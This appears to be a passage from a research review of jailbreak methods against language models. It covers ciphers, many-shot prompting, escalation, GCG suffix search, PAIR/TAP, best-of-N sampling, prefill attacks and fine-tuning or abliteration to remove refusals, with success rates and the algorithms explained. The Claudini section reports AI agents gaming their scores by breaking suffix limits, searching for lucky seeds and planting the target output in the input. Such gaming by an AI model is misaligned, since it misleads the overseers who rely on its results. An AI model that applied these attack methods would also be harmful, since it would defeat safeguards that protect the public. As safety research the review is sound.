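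Much of the difference between models comes from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question tended to answer it correctly. The jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that need reasoning than on those that need recall. Across models, scores fell by 21.8% on the most reasoning-heavy test and 12.0% on the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training.

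Most ciphers failed against Anthropic's deployed classifier. Complex ones, such as an encoding based on Fibonacci numbers, got 52 to 92% of harmful biology prompts past it but reduced the model's ability by about a third. These percentages count every exchange the classifier did not block, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer. An attacker using ciphers therefore has to choose between a simple one that the classifier catches and a complex one that worsens the model's answer. This trade-off provides less protection as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it.

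*IndicSafeEval* found that persuasive jailbreaks succeeded more often in English and Hindi, in which the models were fluent, than in some other Indian languages. The lower success rates often reflected the models' poor command of a language rather than better safety. Jailbreaks in those languages could therefore succeed more often as models become more fluent, unless safety training in those languages also improves.

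### Many-shot prompting

A many-shot prompt begins with a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and it ends with the real request. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their prompt, an ability called in-context learning, so a few hundred of these answers make another one likely.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples came from a model with no safety training, and the attack was tested mainly on Claude 2.0. Five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on requests for violent, deceptive and other forbidden content. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens.

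The success of the attack follows a power law. With n examples,

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when a harmful answer is improbable and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast each additional example helps, and K is a floor that no number of examples can get below. If K is zero and the attack starts to work once the left side falls to some level L, the attacker needs

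n = (C / L)^(1/α) examples.

If α is 0.5, safety training that doubles C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples. But a second jailbreak that halves C cancels that increase.

This is roughly what happened in the experiments. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised C, which made a harmful answer to a single bare request less likely, but neither reduced α. Training on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples each had the same result. Extra safety training therefore increases the number of examples the attack needs, which may be enough protection for a model that accepts only short prompts. But during 2023, the longest prompts that models accepted grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

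Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that the attack uses the same ability. Preventing the attack without damaging that ability may be difficult. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples and so needed fewer. The results fit Wolf and colleagues' impossibility argument, though Claude 2.0 needed far more examples than the roughly three sentences that were enough in their experiments.

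An attacker does not need examples of the information they want. When the final request concerned deception, a mix of examples from all the other categories of harm worked as well as examples of deception. Examples about discrimination alone failed, so variety matters more than a matching subject.

The simplest defence the researchers tried, adding a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt, worked best. It reduced the success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61% to 2%, while showing the model some refusals first reduced it only to 54%. The researchers did not test whether the warning makes the model worse at harmless tasks. The plain version of the attack works only through a programming interface, because chat apps don't let users insert a fake conversation history.

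The newer results vary widely by model. Mia and colleagues recorded a 2% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B for an attack with in-context examples, but they used the older version with only a few examples, which the power law predicts will do badly. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) compared the many-shot version with its own attack, which places the request in a long, harmless text. Many-shot prompting had a 12.5% success rate on Mistral, against 54.5% for the harmless text, but it was highly effective on Gemini Flash. Many-shot prompting is also easier for an input filter to catch because its examples are openly harmful.

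Many-shot prompting is more promising for attackers when combined with other attacks. According to the post *best of n jailbreaking*, adding many-shot examples to repeated sampling reached the same success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 times faster. By late 2025 many-shot prompting still worked alone on some models, but its main value may be in speeding up other attacks.

### Gradual escalation

In an escalating conversation, the user begins with a harmless question on the subject and asks for a little more each time, often building on what the model has just written, so no single message contains the whole harmful request. Two published methods automate this. Crescendo (2024) breaks the goal into steps, and Foot-in-the-Door (2025) is named after the sales technique of asking for a small favour before a large one.

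Safety training includes few such conversations, and the model's own earlier answers also make a refusal less likely. They become part of the text it is continuing, so another answer looks like the natural next step. These conversations are also hard to filter. Giarrusso and colleagues note that labels based on harmful content give a detector little evidence until late in the conversation, when the steering has already happened. In their challenge, gradual escalation used on its own succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations, and no other hand-written technique used alone had more successes.

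There is less evidence on recent models for these attacks than for the other families. Mia and colleagues include Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door in their 2026 survey, but tested neither in their main comparison of nine attacks. They remark that Crescendo does less well on complex tasks unless the attacker keeps refining it. They did test TRACE, a 2026 attack on agents that splits up a harmful task and adjusts the pieces according to feedback. The agent's final answers, written by Llama-3.1-8B, were harmful 11.5% of the time, slightly less than the 13.5% without any attack. But the share of its plans that were unsafe rose from 26% to 91%, so splitting up a task clearly still changes what a small model does.

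### Human attackers and automated ones

The best evidence on attacks that unfold over several turns comes from human attackers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. For each of 240 harmful requests, a red-teamer had 30 minutes in a chat window. A second could start afresh if the first got only a partial answer, and a third stepped in if a reviewer rejected the result. A final check by GPT-4o then discarded 6 to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted.

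For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. The figure for the fourth defence, CYGNET, comes from its developers.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attacks | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | Disrupts internal states linked to harmful content | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Trains against disturbances to internal states | 10.0% | 75.4% |
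| DERTA | Trains refusals further into the answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | A closed system related to RR | 0% | 70.4% |

A successful jailbreak took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Automated attacks poorly predicted how the defences would do against human ones. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, but the red-teamers broke it more often. DERTA, which addresses shallow safety training by extending refusal training beyond the first few tokens, did worst against both kinds of attack.

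The table compares people and automated attacks under different conditions. The red-teamers could use as many turns as they liked, and 92% of their successful jailbreaks used more than one, while every automated attack had a single turn. The experiment therefore can't separate human skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. But two of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights, which the people did not. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. Still, a defence that stops nearly all single-turn automated attacks may fail within a quarter of an hour against a person.

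All four defences protected a small model from 2024. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues replayed 28 jailbreaks, most of which also came from experienced red-teamers, and Anthropic's latest classifier stopped most of them. But the experiment used fixed templates, so it shows that the classifier handles attacks people had already found, which is easier than resisting people who can adapt their attacks to its responses.

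### Why a patch for one wording misses the next

After the experiment, Li and colleagues asked the red-teamers what had worked. Several had relied on asking for the opposite of a proper answer, which worked well against DERTA and CYGNET. This almost never worked against LAT, but one red-teamer got past LAT by asking for a certain tone of voice. RR produced gibberish when certain terms came up, so red-teamers got around it by defining new words for the same things. One red-teamer complained that even a question about what doctors do could set off the gibberish. A defence tied closely to particular words can therefore miss harmful requests and disrupt answers to harmless ones.

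Attacks in ordinary language are hard to block because the same harmful request can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Zeng and colleagues tested this almost directly by having a model reword the persuasive prompts before the target received them, which should have stopped the attack if it depended on exact wording. Success fell from 92% to 34% on Llama-2-7B but only to 60% on GPT-4, probably because the stronger model could still follow the argument. Blocking particular techniques would not work well either, because their effectiveness varied with the request. Logical appeals were very effective for obtaining unauthorised legal advice and less so for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern.

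Anil and colleagues changed the user and assistant labels in many-shot prompts by swapping them, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The changes shifted C but hardly affected α. They seem to have made the attack more effective, perhaps because the new format was further from anything in safety training. A filter that looks for the usual labels would have missed the translated and replaced ones.

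Iyer and colleagues sort attacks into 507 types, some still hypothetical, and half of the types work by persuasion, deception or obfuscation. A developer who adds last month's jailbreak to the training data trains the model on one of a very large number of possible attacks. How well that training generalizes depends on what the examples have in common.

Broader defences seem to also protect against attacks they weren't designed for. Zeng and colleagues designed three defences against persuasion and found that they also helped against other kinds of attack. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 66% with no guidance and 78% when the instructions described the known techniques. It missed 18 of the 91 both times.

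## Attacks found by automated search

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes time and some skill. Automated search replaces that effort with computation. A program proposes inputs, measures how close each one comes to producing a harmful answer, and builds on the best ones.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens of apparent gibberish. The search looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If x is the whole input, suffix included, and y_1 to y_H are the tokens of an agreeing opening, the search tries to make this loss as small as possible:

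L(x) = − Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1})

The loss is zero when the model is certain to write the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. The opening has to restate the request as well as agree to it. Otherwise a suffix could succeed by changing the subject, such as by asking for a joke. The loss doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues relied on the model to continue once it had agreed. The shallowness of safety training, which Qi and colleagues measured a year later, helps explain why it often does.

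Minimising the loss is difficult because text comes in whole tokens. An attack on an image classifier can lower the loss by making each pixel very slightly brighter or darker, but a token in a suffix can only be swapped for another whole token, and tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common. Trying every suffix is infeasible, because 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3, give about 10^102 possible strings. A search that changes one token at a time has only 20 × 128,255 swaps to choose from at each step, or about 2.6 million.

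That is still too many to test at every step, so GCG uses the model's weights to draw up a shortlist. It represents the token in each position as a list with one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. The model's arithmetic also works for fractions between 0 and 1, even though no real text corresponds to them, so the loss has a gradient g, which gives its slope with respect to each entry. Replacing token a with token v should then change the loss by roughly

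g_v − g_a

A single backward pass through the model provides this estimate for every possible swap. The estimate is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one, so GCG checks a sample of the promising swaps properly. Zou and colleagues used these settings for each step:

1. In each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
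2. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model to find the true loss for each.
3. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start again from the new suffix.

After 500 steps the search has tested 256,000 strings. Testing every single swap at every step would have taken about 1.3 billion.

To find one suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over 25 harmful requests, including each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests. AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position before looking for a replacement token, reached 35% with the same number of tests per step. Vicuna-7B was much easier to attack, and both methods worked on 98% of new requests.

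GCG can pick any token in the vocabulary, so its suffixes can include glitch tokens. Because the suffixes are gibberish, they are easy to defend against with perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, and with SmoothLLM, which randomly alters the prompt.

### How well optimised strings transfer

GCG needs the model's weights, so it can't be run directly on closed models. Zou and colleagues instead optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, and then tested them on closed models with 388 harmful requests.

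| Model | Plain request | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the last column, where the attacker gets four chances per request. PaLM 2 also returned eight answers per prompt, any of which could count as a success. Zou and colleagues suggest that the figure for GPT-3.5 may be high partly because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that transfer got worse in the second half of a long search, as the suffix adapted too closely to the models that supplied the gradients.

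Later work suggests that transfer is much less reliable. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that success depends on the model, the request and the particular suffix. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also worked better on the less strictly trained Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took GCG strings that had worked on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The strings succeeded 24 to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, a far larger model from the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were prompt injections, so the rates for jailbreaks could differ. Still, an attacker who wants to use gibberish strings on a leading closed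 model probably needs a closely related open-weight model, and usually there isn't one.

### Readable prompts and a second model as attacker

AutoDAN, also from 2023, searches for jailbreaks that read like ordinary text. It starts with hand-written DAN-style prompts and refines them with a genetic algorithm. In each generation it scores the prompts with nearly the same loss as GCG, keeps the best, swaps sentences and words between them, and has a language model reword some of the results. Because the score depends on the target's token probabilities, AutoDAN is mainly an attack on open-weight models. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured AutoDAN's success rates at 87% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but 29% on Llama-3.1-8B and 17% on Llama-3.3-70B.

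PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs access only to the target model's answers. A second language model writes a jailbreak and revises it after each refusal, while a scorer rates each answer for harmfulness. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) works on several prompts at once. The attacker model writes a few variants of each, the program discards the weak ones, and the attacker then writes variants of the rest. The attacker is usually an open-weight model with its refusals removed so that it will write jailbreaks.

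TAP's extra breadth helps against many strong models. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that TAP succeeded on 79% of requests with GPT-5.1, compared with 49% for PAIR. The gap was wider on Claude Opus 4.5, where TAP succeeded on 49% and PAIR on 4%. TAP also used fewer queries per success, averaging 26 compared with 35 for PAIR. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, TAP succeeded on only 6% of requests and PAIR on 19%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

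In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' own attack, the target model, rather than a separate attacker, generates the material for a search that steers a conversation towards the harmful request in small steps. Across 11 models, the attack succeeded on 95% of requests with about eight queries each, though on only 61% with Claude Opus 4.5.

A much larger test found far lower rates on newer Claude models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran up to four kinds of attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

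| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% (incomplete run) | not run |
| One persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The strict judging accounts for some of the difference. The panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes that PAIR's own scorer reported against Opus 4.8. If Franco had relied on that scorer, the 7.7% figure would have been about 49%.

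Fable 5 resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8 did, mostly because it more often returned no reply. It replied to 56% of TAP's attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 appears less resistant than Fable 5, especially to plain persuasion, but Franco used a newer attacker model for that round, so better attacks may explain some of the decline. Successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement.

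### Reasoning models as attackers

In PAIR and TAP, a program controls what the attacker does next. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, left out most of that control. They gave four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) a system prompt with a harmful goal and some persuasive strategies. Each attacker then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without further supervision. The targets could see the whole conversation, so an attacker could build trust before making the harmful request. Flattery and rapport-building were the most common tactics, followed by claims of an educational or research purpose.

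The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 harmful requests drew an answer with the highest harm score in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. With all four attackers pooled, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two requests. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no model exceeded 4.3%.

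The attackers' results varied just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give a top-scoring answer on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%. Qwen3 tended to reveal its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped after its first success, in some cases because it identified the answer as harmful and refused to continue.

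Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of reasoning models can wear down the safeguards of older ones. Their experiment shows that a reasoning model can run a jailbreak with very little help. It is weaker evidence that the attacks succeed because of reasoning, since the control was a single direct request. A model without reasoning might also have done well if given ten turns and the same list of strategies.

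OpenAI has since trained a model specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process, in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders improve against one another. The attacker can change one thing the defender will read, such as a search result, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the defender fails, and the defender when it resists and still finishes its task. An attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real adversary could not reach, earns no reward.

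GPT-Red's main purpose is prompt injection. It found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, it succeeded more often than the human contestants. One of its attacks was a search result written to look like the defender's own reasoning, which the defender then treated as something it had already worked out. GPT-Red learned to exploit this weakness through training, while Ye and colleagues exploited it deliberately.

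### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest automated attack tries random variations of a request without using earlier failures to choose the next one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests, made small random changes to each, such as scrambled letters and unusual capitalization, and sent new versions until one got a harmful answer. They checked the apparent successes by hand.

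Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The success rate rose to 41% with up to 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with up to 10,000. For GPT-4o, it was about 50% after 100 versions and 89% after 10,000. Trying 100 versions on GPT-4o cost only $9 for the whole set of requests. Similar random changes also worked on requests in images and speech. Hughes and colleagues got 67% on CYGNET, where other automated attacks had reportedly failed, although they had to adjust the system prompt.

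The attack benefits from randomness in both the changes to the prompt and the sampling of each token in the answer. The changes matter more, as 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 22 times as often on GPT-4o as 500 repeats of the plain request. Hughes and colleagues found no significant link between the kind of change and the content of the request.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 is therefore little use against someone who can keep trying without penalty.

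The formula overestimates the success rate when applied to a whole set of requests with one average p. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 41% success rate after 100 tries corresponds to a chance of about 0.5% per try, which would give over 99% after 1,000. The measured rate was only 78% after 10,000. Some requests are much harder than others, so a failed try is evidence that the next one will fail.

Tries on a single request can also depend on one another. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent an altered prompt that had already worked, it worked again 15 to 46% of the time, depending on the model. So two tries with the same wording tend to have the same result, and an attacker does better to change the wording each time. In an extreme case, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 tries in their own experiment for *Depth, Not Breadth* were identical, because the prompt was fixed and they had turned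 off the target's random sampling. They turned sampling on and reran everything.

The corrected experiment tested SAGE, a defence that has the model judge each request before answering it, against harmful requests disguised as code to complete. On Llama-3.1-8B, the disguise succeeded in 4.7% of single tries, but with 100 tries of the same prompt it succeeded at least once for 67 of 100 requests. Each try gave the model another chance both to misjudge the request and to answer it. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of single tries, but with 100 tries the disguise still succeeded for 12 of 100 requests. Under a stricter standard that required specific and usable detail, the totals fell to 24 requests on Llama and one on Gemma.

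Automated attacks use queries more efficiently when the attacker learns from failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with a sequence in which the attacker model saw the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of queries, the sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew as the number of queries increased. The task was to make a GPT-5-series model break instructions from its developer, which only partly overlaps with getting a model to give harmful help.

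### The scaling law for repeated tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rises with the number of tries N in a regular way:

−log(attack success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Developers can use this regularity to estimate how often an attacker who makes more attempts would succeed. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts on text to predict the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

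This power law is compatible with the formula for repeated tries, even though the chance of failure shrinks exponentially under that formula. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that each request on its own follows the exponential formula. The power law appears only in the average over requests, and it comes from the hardest ones.

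Suppose that the share of requests with a success chance near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small, with C as the constant of proportionality. For small p, the chance that all k tries fail, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−kp), so the share of requests still unbroken after k tries is about

C ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. When few requests remain unbroken, this share is nearly equal to −log(attack success rate), which gives the law that Hughes and colleagues measured. If b is 0.5, ten times as many tries leave about a third of the remaining requests unbroken. If b is 1, they leave a tenth. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions only such a spread of difficulty produces a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the law because it had no group of very hard requests. The attack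 broke every one within the budget, and success rose faster than any power law.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that b isn't constant. He models each request as a barrier, with heights that follow a bell curve across requests. The chance of success falls exponentially with height, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the effective b rises slowly with the number of tries. When fitted to at most 100 tries per request, his model predicted results for 10,000.

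If Biroli is right, extrapolating a fixed power law underestimates what a patient attacker can achieve. The original forecasts were indeed too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. His evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion weights. In most of his experiments, he added noise directly to the embeddings, which an outside attacker cannot do to a closed model.

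### AI agents that design the search

People designed the search procedure in all these methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed it, though they didn't write the jailbreaks themselves. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Claude Code, began with the code and results of 33 published attack methods, mostly descendants of GCG. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget and used the outcome to plan the next round.

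The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reads messages and labels them safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful query, and the researchers then ran the best ones on 40 new queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The strongest published method got 47.5% of them labelled safe. The best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80%. These rates measure only how often queries got past the filter, and an attacker would still have to get a harmful answer out of the model behind it.

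A second experiment tested whether the algorithms work on other models and tasks. The agent practised on three older open-weight models, searching for suffixes that make a model write ten randomly chosen tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The goal in each test case was to make the model write one particular word instead of its proper answer. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automated tuning. The algorithm still needed SecAlign's weights to compute each suffix, so the result is not evidence that finished suffixes transfer to closed models.

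The agents reached these results mostly by recombining earlier methods. One of the two best algorithms against the safeguard model combined the smoothed gradients of one published attack with the candidate scoring of another. Most later versions only adjusted numerical settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to help a search that had stopped improving. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6, and both beat GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6 also independently arrived at the same basic idea as Opus 4.6.

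Opus 4.6 did much worse without the full library of earlier work. Its best loss on the practice task was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, against 0.12 with the full library. *Claudini* suggests that the agent's lack of originality may come from the set-up, which made it run a complete attack to test each idea. The paper therefore treats the results as a lower limit on what such agents can do.

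The agents also cheated. Late in its first run against the safeguard model, Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements and began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds and start each search from the previous best answer. Its score on the training query improved greatly, but the gains did not carry over to new queries. On the random-token task, GPT-5.5 noticed it could place the desired output inside the input, which lowered the loss without producing a better algorithm. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

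## Writing the start of the answer, or changing the weights

GCG, PAIR and best-of-N sampling all search for a more effective prompt. An attacker who can write the start of the model's answer, or change the model's weights, can skip most of that search.

### Starting the answer for the model

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the assistant's message, so the model's first choice of token comes partway through an answer. If x is the conversation and a_1 to a_k are the attacker's tokens, the model draws its next token from

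p(y_{k+1} | x, a_1 … a_k)

This calculation doesn't depend on who wrote a_1 to a_k, so the model continues them as it would its own words. Safety training acts mostly on the opening of an answer, so when someone else writes that opening, the model may never start a refusal that it would have begun with the first token.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, ran the largest study of the method. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six developers. The 179 requests mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that does not refuse requests wrote most of the prefills, producing five of each kind for every request. Two safeguard models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. An attack counted as a success only if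 one judge rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness to an attacker and the other labelled it harmful.

When attackers could try all 115 prefills on each request, their success rate approached 100% on nearly all of the large recent models. Even on the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, they succeeded on 75% of requests. Repeated attempts explain some of this success, since DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests when given 115 tries with no prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused direct requests most reliably, so the prefills accounted for more of the success on those models. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

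Success depended heavily on the wording of the opening. Averaged over six recent models, a general offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an offer that named the subject of the request on 47.1%, and text imitating an internal system message on 73.7%. Recent models can evidently often still refuse after an opening that merely agrees to help.

An attacker can write the start of a reasoning model's working notes or of its final answer. After a prefill in the notes, DeepSeek-R1 and several other models often wrote well-organised harmful instructions there, then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these as successes, which is fair because anyone running the model can read the notes. This attack had a success rate of only 25% on the larger gpt-oss model. But when the attack skipped the notes and started the final answer, both gpt-oss models gave harmful answers to at least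 99% of requests.

Skipping the notes makes the model less capable. gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2% on a mathematics test, but almost all the prefills lowered its score by 10 to 54 points. A prefill tailored to the way this model assesses requests lowered the score by only 4.8 points and still worked on 92.2% of the harmful requests. Most of those requests needed factual knowledge more than reasoning, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

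### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI has since tested two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but all three attacks bypassed its refusals almost every time.

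| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reused public jailbreak | User message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invented authority | User and system messages | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill with a fake safety assessment | Both messages and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak was written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and had circulated on social media. It worked on the new model without changes, so DeepSeek had either not tried to fix the weakness or not succeeded. Prefilling the start of the answer took ten times as long as reusing this jailbreak and worked no better. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike the Claude models that lost accuracy when working through complex ciphers.

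In November, FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by asking it for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they started each of its answers with the same short text, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every domain they tested.

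The earlier prefill study had given the attacker many prefills for each request, most of them written for that request. A single fixed text is a much more serious weakness because it is a universal jailbreak, which others can copy without understanding why it works. The 0.3% figure also shows that testing with direct requests alone can reveal little about a model whose users control the start of its answers.

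### Which providers accept a prefill

Prefill has ordinary uses, such as making a model answer in a particular format. In 2024, Anthropic offered it to developers using Claude for "better steerability", as Qi and colleagues noted, but dropped it from the 4.6 models onwards. OpenAI has not offered it. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told developers that prefill would be useful but that the company had no plans to allow it. DeepSeek's official API accepted prefills in May 2026, and Struppek and colleagues write that several other providers' APIs support them.

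A provider that blocks prefill stops this attack only on its own servers. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can still write the start of its answers.

### Fine-tuning away the refusals

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It reduces the same kind of loss as GCG, but it changes the model's weights instead of the prompt, and its loss covers every token of the desired answer instead of only the opening. When the examples pair harmful requests with full answers, the loss is highest on the first few tokens, where a safety-trained model assigns high probability to a refusal. The gradients are largest there too, so training quickly changes the opening words on which refusals depend.

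Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before training, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, probably because ordinary training examples almost always show the assistant answering. Training on them makes the model more likely to begin any reply with an answer, and a refusal that depends on a few opening tokens is easy to override. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers can therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

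Fine-tuning attacks also work on some closed models, because several providers let customers fine-tune models on their servers. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, showed that the attacks worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models their developers offered for fine-tuning. All three services had extra safety measures, such as limits on the training data. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes a stronger variant, in which the attacker trains a model to comply with requests that use one particular jailbreak, then uses that jailbreak with each request. According to that paper, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service screened for harmful fine-tuning, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

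OpenAI ran such an attack on gpt-oss before releasing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its researchers removed the model's refusals without reducing its abilities, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only helpfulness. They then made the model as dangerous as they could by training it on biology tasks with web browsing, and on hacking exercises in a coding environment. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. OpenAI said this finding contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

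Adversarial fine-tuning is a better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals, because it assumes that someone will remove them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release.

### Models with their refusals already removed

An attacker with the weights can edit out the refusal direction, a procedure hobbyists call abliteration, instead of training the model. This takes far less computation than training, and people publish the edited models for others to download. FAR.AI used one of them to write its prefills. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) discusses the "abliteration problem" as part of terrorist misuse of AI.

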